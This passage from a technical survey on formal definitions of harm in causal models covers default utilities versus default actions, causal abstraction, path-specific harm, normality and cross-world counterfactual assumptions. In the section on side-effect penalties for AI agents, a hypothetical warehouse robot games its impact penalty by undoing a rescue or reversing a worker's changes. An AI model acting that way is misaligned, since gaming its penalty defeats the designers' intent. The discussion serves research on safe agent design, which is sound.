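| do nothing, fence | injured, unhurt | yes | yes | yes |
| do nothing, fence | 0, 0.5, 1 | no | no | no |

*Quantifying Harm* defines the amount of harm as the lower of the default utility and util(o′), minus util(o). If several alternatives give a positive result, the amount is the largest of them. The amount is 0.5 in each of the first three rows, so Bob's third option makes the harm strict without making it larger.

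### The rescue that broke an arm

Beckers and colleagues also discuss an example from Shiffrin. Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica pulls her out by the arm and accidentally breaks it. Shiffrin thinks Veronica harmed Betty, because she could have pulled her out without breaking her arm.

Let P = 0 if Veronica does nothing and P = 1 if she pulls Betty out and breaks Betty's arm. If these are the only values, the alternative to the rescue is that Betty drowns, which is worse than a broken arm. H2 therefore fails, and Veronica did not harm Betty, whatever the default is.

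The model can also include P = 2 for a rescue without injury. Veronica then harmed Betty if the default utility is that of being saved unhurt, but not if it is that of drowning, because H1 fails. Beckers and colleagues find the lower default defensible, since Betty presumably cared only about getting out alive.

In both the rescue and the two-option car example, the action causes a smaller injury and prevents a larger one. Yet the car harmed Bob and Veronica did not harm Betty, because the two-option rescue model has no counterpart to the variables FH and CH. We can add one variable for the broken arm, equal to P, and another for drowning, equal to 1 − P, and let Betty be unhurt if both are 0. If we then freeze the drowning variable at 0 and set P to 0, Betty neither drowns nor breaks her arm. With the higher default, Veronica now harmed her, though not strictly, even without a third option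 in the model.

Dividing a course of action into steps can also change which action counts as harmful. In a case from Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, Barney takes Pill A on Monday and skips Pill B on Tuesday. Pill A alone cures him partly, both pills would have cured him fully, and without Pill A he would not have improved at all. Beckers and colleagues use a separate variable for each pill and conclude that taking Pill A did not harm him. Skipping Pill B did harm him if the default is a full cure. A modeler could instead use a single variable with four values, one for each combination of pills taken. In that model, taking Pill A alone harmed Barney, because taking both pills is another value of the same variable.

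### Which alternatives were available

Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people may disagree about whether an injury-free rescue was possible. They say that modelers need guidelines for such choices, but they do not provide any.

The widest reading of "available" includes everything that was physically possible. If Bob could have steered around the stationary car, perhaps his car could have done so by itself. On this reading, many injuries count as strict harm, because some combination of steering and braking would often have avoided them.

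A narrower reading includes only the actions the system could take as built, which for Bob's car are F = 0 and F = 1. But then the manufacturer partly determines the verdict by choosing which options to build in. If a system has only one possible action, there is no x′, so nothing it does can count as harm.

One could instead include whatever a competent designer would have provided. That avoids both results but requires a standard of good design from outside the causal model.

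We can add a variable D for the manufacturer's decision, which may seem a better thing to blame than the car's action, with D = 0 if the manufacturer leaves out the alert and D = 1 if it includes it. If Bob would have reacted in time, both leaving out the alert and the car's action count as strict harm. The car's action still counts because F needs the value 2 to represent what the car does when D = 1, and the definition lets us set F to 2 even when D = 0.

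*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) attaches a set of allowed interventions to each model, and that set could in principle exclude this intervention. The usual definitions of actual cause have no such restriction.

A definition of harm can also compare an action only with what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. If he had not done that, he would have sprayed both eyes, but he could also have left Batman alone. Under this definition the Joker did not harm Batman, which is why Carlson and colleagues use the case as an objection. Beckers and colleagues consider every value in the action variable's range, so under their definition the Joker harmed Batman, but only if the range includes "no tear gas".

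Hospitals could face the same dispute. Beckers and colleagues imagine an automated system that overlooks an operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had made the diagnosis. But the hospital argues that using the system is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The paper treats this as a disagreement about the default utility, but it could also be described as a disagreement about whether the range should include diagnosis by a human.

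### Total cholesterol

Merging values can make it unclear what an intervention does. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines illustrated this with total cholesterol, which scientists once considered important for heart disease risk. The total includes LDL cholesterol, which is harmful, and HDL cholesterol, which is protective, so the effect of a diet that raises the total depends on which type it raises. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald, Bongers and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to explain why studies of diet and heart disease seemed to conflict.

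Suppose a patient's HDL is 50, her LDL is 120 and her VLDL is 30, so her total cholesterol is 200. Setting the total to 230 could mean raising LDL to 150 or raising HDL to 80. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) represents the total and its parts in one model by requiring that the parts add up to the total. Setting the total to a new value then contradicts the equations for the parts, unless the modeler disconnects at least one of those equations. If the modeler disconnects only the equation for LDL, LDL becomes 230 − 50 − 30 = 150.

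Halpern and Hitchcock avoid this problem by ruling out variables whose values are logically related. They give the example of one variable for whether Martha says hello and another for whether she says hello loudly. Their rule would keep the total and all its parts from appearing as separate variables in one model.

In a dispute about harm, the patient's actual LDL and HDL levels are definite, but the levels she would have had under the alternative may not be. If she complains that a clinic should have lowered her total cholesterol, one cannot apply H2 until someone specifies how. Replacing "lower total cholesterol" with a list of diets removes the ambiguity, but it also gives her more alternatives, and H2 requires only that one of them would have been better for her.

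### When a coarse model is an abstraction

Researchers have tried to define when a modeler can safely merge values or variables. They start with a detailed model, a coarse model, and a map τ from the states of the detailed model to those of the coarse one. Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result with τ should give the same answer as translating the intervention first and performing it in the coarse model.

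Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation for models with probabilities. The modeler lists the allowed interventions and supplies a second map, ω, which translates each of them into an intervention on the coarse model. The coarse model is an exact transformation if, for every allowed intervention i,

P_coarse(ω(i)) = τ(P_detailed(i)),

where P(i) is the probability distribution over states after intervention i, and ω preserves the order in which some interventions extend others.

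This example slightly extends one in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025). A bird pecks at red objects but not at blue ones. Suppose the detailed color variable has the values crimson, scarlet, cyan and navy, and the bird pecks at the first two. The map τ translates crimson and scarlet as red, translates cyan and navy as blue, and leaves pecking unchanged. If we set the detailed color to cyan, the bird does not peck, which translates as "blue, no pecking". If we translate the intervention first, it becomes "set the color to blue", and the coarse model also predicts no pecking. The two results also match for the other three colors.

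Now suppose the bird pecks at scarlet but not at crimson. Setting the color to scarlet and setting it to crimson both become "set the color to red" in the coarse model, but only the first makes the bird peck, so no equation in that model can match both. Total cholesterol is too coarse a variable for the same reason.

Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations are too easy to find, because the modeler chooses both which interventions are allowed and how to translate them from one model to the other. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are independent in the second. If the first model allows only interventions on X₁, and the second allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

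Their own notion, τ-abstraction, derives the translation of interventions from τ. An intervention X ← x on the detailed model translates to Y ← y only if the states with X = x map onto exactly the coarse states with Y = y. Every coarse state must also be the image of some detailed state. Writing M(u, i) for the state that results from intervention i in context u, they require that

τ(M_detailed(u, i)) = M_coarse(τ_U(u), ω_τ(i))

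for every context u and every allowed intervention i. Here τ_U translates contexts and ω_τ is the derived translation of interventions.

For example, a coarse model can divide 99 voters into three groups of 33 and record only the number of votes in favor within each group. Setting all 33 votes in a group then translates into setting that group's total, but setting one person's vote has no translation because it leaves the total open.

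A strong τ-abstraction allows every intervention on the detailed model that has a translation, and every intervention on the coarse model must be the translation of one of these. A constructive abstraction, such as the bird example, must also divide the detailed variables into separate groups, one for each coarse variable. There may be one more group, which the coarse model leaves out.

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion. Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, apart from minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive.

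Most scientific models match the underlying system only roughly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure the largest distance between the detailed and coarse models' answers across all allowed interventions and contexts. If that distance is at most α, the coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α, and an error of 0 makes it a τ-abstraction. The modeler also has to choose the distance function, and one researcher might ignore errors about people's gender while another ignores errors about their height.

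They also propose handling ambiguous interventions by assigning probabilities to the detailed interventions behind each coarse one. For example, someone could set a room's temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes an even temperature much more likely. With probabilities for different diets, a change in total cholesterol would have a definite average effect. That would help someone planning a diet program, but a claim that a clinic harmed a particular patient would still depend on which diet is compared with hers.

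*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that builds a coarse model even when the merged values have different effects. It reconstructs detailed inputs from the coarse ones and then applies the detailed equations.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) criticises existing definitions of abstraction for relying on intuitions about which models should count. It argues that a transformation should instead preserve the validity of a model's claims about interventions, and constructs a τ-abstraction that fails to preserve it.

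### The same predictions but a different verdict

A coarse model can correctly predict the effect of every intervention on its own variables and still lead to a different verdict on causation or harm than a more detailed model. The three-variable rock model makes the same predictions as the five-variable model for every way of setting the two throws and the bottle. If these are the only allowed interventions, it is a τ-abstraction of the five-variable model, but only in the five-variable model does Suzy's throw alone count as a cause. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) limits interventions on the detailed model to variables that have a counterpart in the coarse model, so the three-variable model would also count as an abstraction under its definition.

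One might reply that the small model is not a strong abstraction. In the larger model, we can set SH to 0, so that Suzy's rock misses. This translates to no intervention at all in the small model. If only Suzy throws and her rock misses, the bottle stays whole, but the small model predicts that it shatters.

But a stricter definition of abstraction does not solve the problem. In the model of Bob's car, we can replace FH and CH with a single variable, Hit, whose four values are "nothing", "fence", "stationary car" and "both". The states of the two models correspond one to one, so no information is lost. The new model is also a constructive abstraction of the old one, with FH and CH in one group and every other variable in a group of its own.

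Yet in the new model, the car did not harm Bob. If we set F to 0, the car hits the stationary car and O = 0. If we also freeze Hit at its actual value, "fence", O stays at 0.5. Neither outcome is better than what happened, so H2 fails. The old verdict relied on freezing CH while FH changed. The new model combines the two in Hit, so that intervention has no translation, just as setting one vote has none when a model records only group totals.

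Combining SH and BH into one four-valued variable also removes the asymmetry between Suzy and Billy, so again only the two throws together count as a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a simpler version of this variable, with one value for "Suzy's rock hits" and another for "Billy's rock hits". They also find that the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw, and they attribute this to the lack of values for both rocks hitting and for neither hitting. The four-valued variable includes those cases, but the model still doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering, so we cannot use their advice to decide whether to combine the variables.

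Beckers and colleagues combine variables in this way when they define harm. They put the whole outcome into one variable, O, because they do not want interventions on its separate parts. A modeler who treats hitting the fence or the stationary car as part of the outcome would therefore not freeze CH, but one who treats it as a step toward the outcome could freeze CH and conclude that the car harmed Bob.

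Merging Bob's two levels of injury is also a constructive abstraction, and it makes the harm strict. A modeler could avoid that by merging only outcomes with equal utility. But this rule does not help with Hit, because Hit leaves the outcomes and their utilities unchanged.

Measuring an abstraction's accuracy does not reveal the problem either. The measure in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) quantifies how far the coarse model's results are from the detailed model's. That error would be zero for the car model with Hit.

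Beckers and Halpern left actual causation across models to future work. Two later papers use coarse models to search for actual causes. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (2024) does so for embedded and cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) extends the approach to systems that involve chance. Its method groups many detailed states into a few abstract ones and looks for a cause in the resulting model. If it finds none, the model may be too coarse, so the method splits one of the abstract states and tries again.

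The 2025 paper states that any actual cause found in this way is also an actual cause in the original model. This holds for the paper's own method but not for constructive abstractions in general. For example, when SH and BH form one variable, the two throws together are an actual cause of the shattering, but in the five-variable model they are not, because Suzy's throw is a cause by itself.

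## The baseline against which harm is measured

Two modelers can agree on the variables, their ranges, the equations and everyone's utilities and still disagree about harm if they compare the actual outcome with different baselines. The two main formal accounts use different kinds of baseline. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, ask how the person would have fared under a default action. Beckers and colleagues ask whether the person's utility ended up below a default level.

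### A default action or a default utility

Richens and colleagues build on what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. That leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so the modeler has to name a default action, written ā. Let a be the actual action, y the actual outcome and U the utility of the person affected. In a deterministic model with a known context, the harm is

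h = max{0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)},

where y′ is the outcome that ā would have produced in that context. If the context is uncertain, they average over the contexts that fit what happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. They prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default action.

In the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the default utility d appears only in H1, and it can be higher than any available action could achieve. For example, the default for a patient may be alive and healthy even when surgery can give only temporary relief. Successful surgery then leaves the patient below the default, but no alternative would have been better, so H2 fails and the surgery did no harm.

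### Golf clubs and tips

Beckers and colleagues discuss two stories that fit the same causal model. In one, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. In the other, he thinks about tipping a waiter but keeps the money. In the model, G = 1 if Batman gives and G = 0 if he doesn't, the outcome is O = G, and the utility is 1 for O = 1 and 0 for O = 0. In both stories, G = 0 is a but-for cause of the worse outcome, so H2 holds.

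Yet it sounds odd to claim that Batman harmed Robin. To Americans, it does not sound odd to claim that he harmed the waiter, whose income depends on tips. No rule that uses only the equations, the context and the utilities can return both verdicts, because all three are the same in the two stories. The default has to separate them:

| Story | Default utility | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
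| Robin has no reason to expect clubs | 0 | keep | no |
| Robin is Batman's caddy and has received clubs every season | 1 | give | yes |
| The waiter works in the United States | 1 | give | yes |
| The waiter works where nobody expects a tip | 0 | keep | no |

Richens and colleagues make the same point with an example in which Alice does not give Bob any golf clubs. If she has no obligation to him, the default is not to give him any, so her action does no harm. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand over the clubs, and the harm is 1.

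Custom, promises and payments therefore decide the verdict, and neither paper gives a general method for turning them into a default. Representing them with extra variables instead cannot make H2 fail if the larger model has to be a conservative extension. Setting G to 1 would still change O from 0 to 1, so keeping the clubs would still be a but-for cause of Robin's going without, and every but-for cause is an actual cause.

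Some philosophers have tried to define harm without a baseline. Elizabeth Harman holds that one person harms another by causing a bad state such as pain, disease or death. Lacking golf clubs is not such a state, so on this account Batman did not harm Robin. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings does harm, although having the other half is not a bad state. Matthew Hanser defines harm as losing a basic good or being prevented from gaining one. Richens and colleagues object that this definition does not attribute the loss to any particular action.

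Ben Bradley considers failing to benefit one of the two most serious problems for theories of harm, and he would replace the concept of harm with concepts that raise fewer problems. Richens and colleagues think the question "Was this harmful?" is only incomplete. They argue that it needs a comparison, just as "Was this treatment effective?" does. In their view, a bystander who does not treat a dying patient has failed to benefit him rather than harmed him, but they note, citing Neil Feit, that such a failure may still be morally reprehensible.

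The two kinds of default give different answers when more than one person is involved. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who owes Bob nothing, keeps her clubs instead of giving them to him, and Eve robs him. With default actions, the modeler can say that Alice's default is to keep the clubs and Eve's is not to rob, so only Eve harmed Bob. With a default utility d, Eve harmed Bob only if d is higher than his utility when robbed. But then H1 also holds for Alice, and H2 holds because Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so Alice harmed him too. Since d applies to the whole model, the modeler can avoid this only by using a separate model for each person.

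### The doctor who followed the guidelines

Using a default action as the baseline also has a problem. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the right medication, to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. They think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But if the default is what the guidelines recommend, the doctor took the default action, so comparing the doctor's action with the default shows no harm.

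Suppose the untreated illness has a utility of 0.6, a cure 1 and the reaction 0.2. If the default action is the guideline treatment, the harm is max{0, 0.2 − 0.2} = 0, and it would be 0 however bad the reaction was. If the default action is no treatment, the harm is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With a default utility of 1, H1 and H2 both hold, so the doctor harmed the patient, and no default action has to be chosen.

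Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison and need not be morally preferable. Any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. When people ask whether the allergic patient was harmed, they usually want to know the treatment's own effects, so the default should be no treatment. In another of their examples, a doctor neglects a duty to treat a patient, who dies. The default in that case is the treatment the guidelines require, so doing nothing was harmful.

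This reply gives the expected verdict in each case, but only because the modeler already knows which comparison is appropriate. The problem is more serious for an automated system, which might apply one default to thousands of decisions. One of their own examples is an AI assistant that manages a patient's health and learns from feedback comparing its actions with standardized treatment rules. If those rules are the default, a harmful side effect of following them never counts as harm.

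Richens and colleagues point out that a default utility also excludes some harms by definition, since H1 fails for anyone who ends up at or above d. Suppose Bob has $1 and Alice steals $5 from his credit account. Eve takes pity on him and gives him $5, which brings him back to $1. If we measure utility in dollars and set d = 1, the theft did no harm. To get a harm of $5, we would need a default of at least $6, which is more than Bob ever had. Default actions alone do not fix this either. If Alice had not stolen the money, Eve would not have given him any and Bob would still have had $1, so the theft counts as harm only if we hold Eve's gift fixed.

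A default based on current practice also moves when practice changes. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, measure harm against the existing standard of care and give a hypothetical example with three options for latent tuberculosis:

- **No treatment:** 1/6 of patients die within a year and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis.
- **Strong antibiotics:** 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis and 1/2 recover with side effects.
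- **Weak antibiotics:** 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists only weak antibiotics and 1/6 recover without side effects.

A patient's possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, recovery with side effects, and recovery without them. Suppose doctors adopt a new treatment whenever it makes at least as many patients better off as worse off. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so doctors adopt them. Compared with strong antibiotics, weak ones also benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so doctors switch to them. But weak antibiotics leave at least 2/3 of patients worse off than no treatment would.

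Doctors would prevent this by using "no treatment" as the baseline throughout, because they would then reject weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud instead recommend comparing expected utilities. If the six outcomes have utilities from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so none is harmful relative to another.

Richens and colleagues' measure also avoids the cycle, because it includes how much better or worse off each patient is. By their theorem, expected benefit exceeds expected harm only if the new treatment has a higher expected utility than the old one, so a series of such changes can never lead back to the first treatment, even if the baseline moves each time.

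### The thief and the mercy shooting

Eve's gift to Bob shows why a modeler may want to leave out part of an action's influence. Richens and colleagues do this with path-specific harm. The modeler selects some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome and computes what would have happened if the default action had replaced the actual one along only those paths. *Total harm* includes all paths, while *direct harm* leaves out those through some intermediate variable, such as another person's reaction.

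They apply this to two stories in which an action prevents something worse:

- **The thief.** Bob has $2. Alice notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is also following him. Alice steals $1 first, which makes it impossible for Eve to steal the full $2.
- **The mercy shooting.** Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to save him, but she can shoot him. She does, and he dies painlessly.

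One model covers both. E = 1 if Eve is present, A = 1 if Alice acts, AB = 1 if her act affects Bob and EB = 1 if Eve's does. Y is Bob's outcome and also his utility. The equations are:

- A = E
- AB = A
- EB = min(E, 1 − AB)
- Y = 1 if AB = 1; Y = 0 if AB = 0 and EB = 1; Y = 2 if both are 0

(Halving Y gives the equations for the autonomous car with two options.) In the actual case, E = 1, so Alice acts, Eve does not, and Y = 1. The default is for Alice to do nothing. To find the total harm, we set A to 0 and let the other variables change accordingly. Eve then acts and Y = 0, which is worse than the actual outcome, so the total harm is 0. To find the direct harm, we again set A to 0 but block the path from AB to EB, which keeps EB at its actual value of 0. Y is then 2, so the direct harm is 2 − 1 = 1.

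Richens and colleagues use direct harm to judge the theft, and find that the thief harmed Bob. For the mercy shooting they use total harm, by which Alice did not harm him. They argue that Alice fired because of what Eve would otherwise have done, so the path through Eve's action matters. They accept that the shooting did direct harm, and conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no unambiguous answer until someone specifies the kind of harm.

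The definition with a default utility requires additional input here too. With d = 2, both of Alice's actions were harmful but not strictly harmful. The modeler can make the mercy shooting count as harmless by lowering d to 1 or less, on the grounds that Bob could no longer expect to survive. Beckers and colleagues similarly treat disagreement about euthanasia as a dispute about the default for a patient in great pain.

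Beckers and colleagues object that modelers who may pick any paths they like can choose them to get the verdict they want, and they ask for a more principled way to choose. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers who estimate the effect of a treatment also have to specify a comparison treatment, and sometimes a set of paths, because the definition of a treatment effect leaves these open. They add that a default utility has to be specified in the same way.

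That is a fair defense of having inputs, but it does not limit how a modeler may choose them. Richens and colleagues offer one guideline, which is to leave out paths that run through other people's actions when assessing an action apart from its effects on their behavior. But this gives a harm of 1 for both the mercy shooting and the theft. Alice's reason for acting distinguishes the two stories, and the model has no variable for it.

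Two more of their examples strengthen the charge of tailoring. In one, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. In the other, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because the officer does not attempt a rescue, but another would have shot him if the officer had. Richens and colleagues conclude that Alice harmed Bob but that the officer did not harm the soldier, who would have died anyway.

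We can simplify the soldier's model by leaving out the sharpshooter who actually fired, since his shot follows from the officer's decision. Let N = 1 if the officer stays on the bank, S = 1 if the other sharpshooter fires and D = 1 if the soldier dies. Then S = 1 − N and D = max(N, S). Alice's robbery has the same two equations, with Alice in place of the officer and Eve in place of the other sharpshooter. In each story, the default is the action not taken, because Alice should not rob anyone and the officer has a duty to help. The verdicts differ only because Richens and colleagues block the path through Eve's action but not the one through the other sharpshooter's.

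Beckers and colleagues avoid this choice by letting H2 hold any variable fixed at its actual value, but their definition then counts the officer as harming the soldier, just as Alice harmed Bob. The harm even counts as strict, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had tried to save him. Richens and colleagues present this as a false positive. They compare the definition to calculating path-specific harm for every possible set of paths and keeping the largest result.

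"Direct harm" also has more than one definition. Richens and colleagues hold the intermediate variable at the value it actually had. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) study harm from treatments across a population in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, and they hold that variable at the value it would have had without the treatment. Their definition reverses the verdict on Alice's theft. Without the theft, Eve would have robbed Bob and left him with nothing. If we hold Eve's robbery fixed, Alice's theft cannot make him any worse off, so she did no direct harm.

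Yan and colleagues also show that total harm can be zero even when there is harm along separate paths. Suppose a drug affects health both directly and by changing the level of toxicity in the body. In half of the patients, the direct effect lowers health from 1 to 0 and the change in toxicity raises it back to 1. In the other half, the direct effect raises health from 0 to 1 and the change in toxicity lowers it back to 0. Nobody is worse off overall, so the total harm is zero, but half of the patients suffer direct harm and the other half suffer indirect harm. The total matters to a patient deciding whether to take the drug as it is, while a chemist who could remove the toxicity would want to know the harm along each path.

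### Poison, antidotes and pens

Theorists of causation had already run into the same difficulty. Two models are isomorphic if renaming the variables in one produces the other. Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) note in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* that people's causal judgments can differ between stories with isomorphic models. Hall, Hitchcock and others therefore proposed that models also include information about what is normal.

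Halpern discusses an example that Hitchcock adapted from Hiddleston. An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Let A = 1 if the assassin holds back, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and VS = 1 if the victim survives, with VS = max(A, B). This is the three-variable rock-throwing model with the variables renamed. The antidote is therefore part of a cause of the victim's survival, and under the 2005 definition it is a cause by itself. Most people would say it was not a cause, since there was no poison to neutralize.

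**Normality.** In this model, the victim dies only if the coffee is poisoned, and a world with poisoned coffee is less normal than the actual one. If AC2 may use only worlds at least as normal as the actual world, neither the antidote nor the assassin's restraint is a cause. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a society where poisoning was common or accepted. The ranking would then no longer exclude worlds with poisoned coffee, and the antidote would again be part of a cause.

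We can instead add a variable PN for "the antidote neutralizes poison", with PN = min(1 − A, B) and VS = max(A, PN). The antidote is then no longer a cause or part of one, because it had nothing to neutralize. But if we hold PN at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0, the victim dies, so the assassin's restraint becomes a cause by itself. Halpern considers this arguably the better solution, but he also reports that people do not regard the restraint as a cause, so the added variable corrects only the verdict on the bodyguard.

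Blanchard and Schaffer use this example and others to argue that theories of causation do not need normality. Halpern disagrees, partly because people take normality into account. He also notes that nobody has proved that added variables can always replace normality.

In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from a department office, and the lack of pens later causes a problem. The rules allow assistants to take pens but not professors. Participants were much more inclined to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did. Yet the problem would not have occurred if either of them had left a pen, so each action is a but-for cause. Each also remains one in every conservative extension of the model, which adds variables without changing the relations among the existing ones. This suggests that adding variables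 cannot explain the difference in judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock explain it by ranking causes according to how normal the world would be in which the person acts differently and the problem is avoided. A world where only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one where only the professor does, because the professor would be breaking the rule, so the professor's action ranks higher as a cause.

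Relying on what is normal adds a second subjective element to judgments of causation, besides the choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this drawback. They also leave the word "normal" ambiguous on purpose, because they expect its statistical and moral senses to affect causal judgments in similar ways.

A ranking also requires a lot of information. Five variables with two values each allow 32 worlds, and there are over 10³⁵ ways to rank them without ties. Halpern and Hitchcock reduce the work by assuming that variables normally obey their equations, so the modeler lists only the exceptions. A default action or default utility is just a single value, but it must be justified by the same customs and rules.

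### Baselines for the side effects of AI agents

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they penalize side effects, which are changes to the environment that the agent's task does not require. The penalty depends on how far the current state is from a baseline state. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for saving a parcel moving along a belt toward a shredder. Meanwhile, a worker takes a box off a shelf.

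If the baseline is the **starting state**, any change counts against the robot, including changes made by other people. The robot can therefore reduce its penalty by putting the worker's box back on the shelf.

The **inaction** baseline is the state that would now exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. The worker would have taken the box anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But the parcel would have been shredded, so once the robot has collected its reward for saving the parcel, it can reduce its penalty by putting the parcel back on the belt.

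The **stepwise inaction** baseline is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing in just the latest step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the parcel safe, so shredding it would now increase the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues combined this last baseline with a measure of lost options in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They penalized an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline state. They pointed out that the agent is not penalized for side effects that would have occurred if it had done nothing. In a moving car, doing nothing can mean running off the road, so an agent could cause the same damage by driving badly and not be penalized. They suggested that following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without reference to the task. The doctor who follows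 the guidelines raises the same problem, because effects that the default would also have caused are not counted.

Later work changed the measure of distance but still needed a baseline. *Low impact agency* (2023) groups relative reachability with attainable utility, which measures how much reward an agent could still obtain. It also describes the later future-tasks approach as a variant of relative reachability. In that approach, losing access to a state matters more if the state would have been easy to reach from the baseline.

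Recent papers on AI safety use different baselines. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) compares a baseline decision that had a harmless outcome with what another decision would have led to according to the agent's internal model. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions and counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average gives that person a worse outcome than the other. The baseline is therefore the action that is worse on average, and it can change with each pair of actions, as in the tuberculosis example.

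*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes withholding an answer the default. The designer specifies a harmful event, and the framework calculates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of that event compared with withholding it. This assumes nothing happens if the system stays silent. If silence is risky, the acceptable level of risk needs a separate analysis, and a system that acts in the world needs a conservative default action or policy.

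## Counterfactual assumptions that data cannot settle

The variables, their ranges, the baseline and everyone's utilities do not together determine how much harm an action did. The counterfactual harm of a treatment depends on comparing a patient's outcome with it to her outcome without it, but an experimenter can observe only one of the two. The modeler therefore has to make a cross-world assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

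### Two treatments with the same survival rate

When it is uncertain what the default action would have led to, Richens and colleagues define the harm as an average over the possibilities:

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y; M) · max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

The symbols a, y, ā and U mean the same as before. Here x stands for the circumstances that the action cannot affect, Y_ā is the outcome under the default action, and the sum runs over the possible values y\* of Y_ā. An action's expected harm is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

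Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. If survival has utility 1, death has utility 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is the share of patients who die with the treatment but would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues calculate this as 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

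Those numbers come from a model with three hidden factors. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Patients on treatment 1 die only if they are resistant and not robust, so they would have died untreated and the harm is 0. Patients on treatment 2 die if they are allergic. Richens and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, so half of the allergic patients would have survived untreated, and the harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

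We can calculate what a trial that recorded only survival would show about the harm, which they do not do. Let h be the share of patients who would live untreated but die if treated. Since 50% survive untreated, 0.5 − h would survive either way. Since 80% survive with treatment, 0.3 + h would survive only if treated. That leaves 0.2 − h who would die either way. No share can be negative, so the trial would show only that h is between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments.

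| Patients who | Share | h = 0 (treatment 1 in the paper) | h = 0.1 (treatment 2 in the paper) | h = 0.2 (also possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| live either way | 0.5 − h | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| live only with treatment | 0.3 + h | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| live only without treatment | h | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| die either way | 0.2 − h | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Survival rates are the same in all three cases, so a larger trial would not show which case is true. For treatment 2, h is 0 if no robust patient is allergic and 0.2 if only robust patients are. Even if doctors could see that a patient had died of an allergic reaction, they would not know whether she was robust.

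The uncertainty is even greater for an individual patient who has died after treatment 2. The harm to her is the probability that she would have lived untreated, which is h/0.2. This probability is 0.5 in the paper's model, but any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with the survival rates.

The definition with a default utility has the same problem. Suppose the default utility is 1 and the range includes no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2. As Richens and colleagues point out, treatment 1 then harms patients who die but would have survived with treatment 2. In their model, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all patients. By our calculation, treatment 2 also harms 0.16, so the two treatments are now equally harmful. But both figures again rely on the assumed independence, and the survival rates alone allow any value from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment.

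### Penalizing harm in decisions

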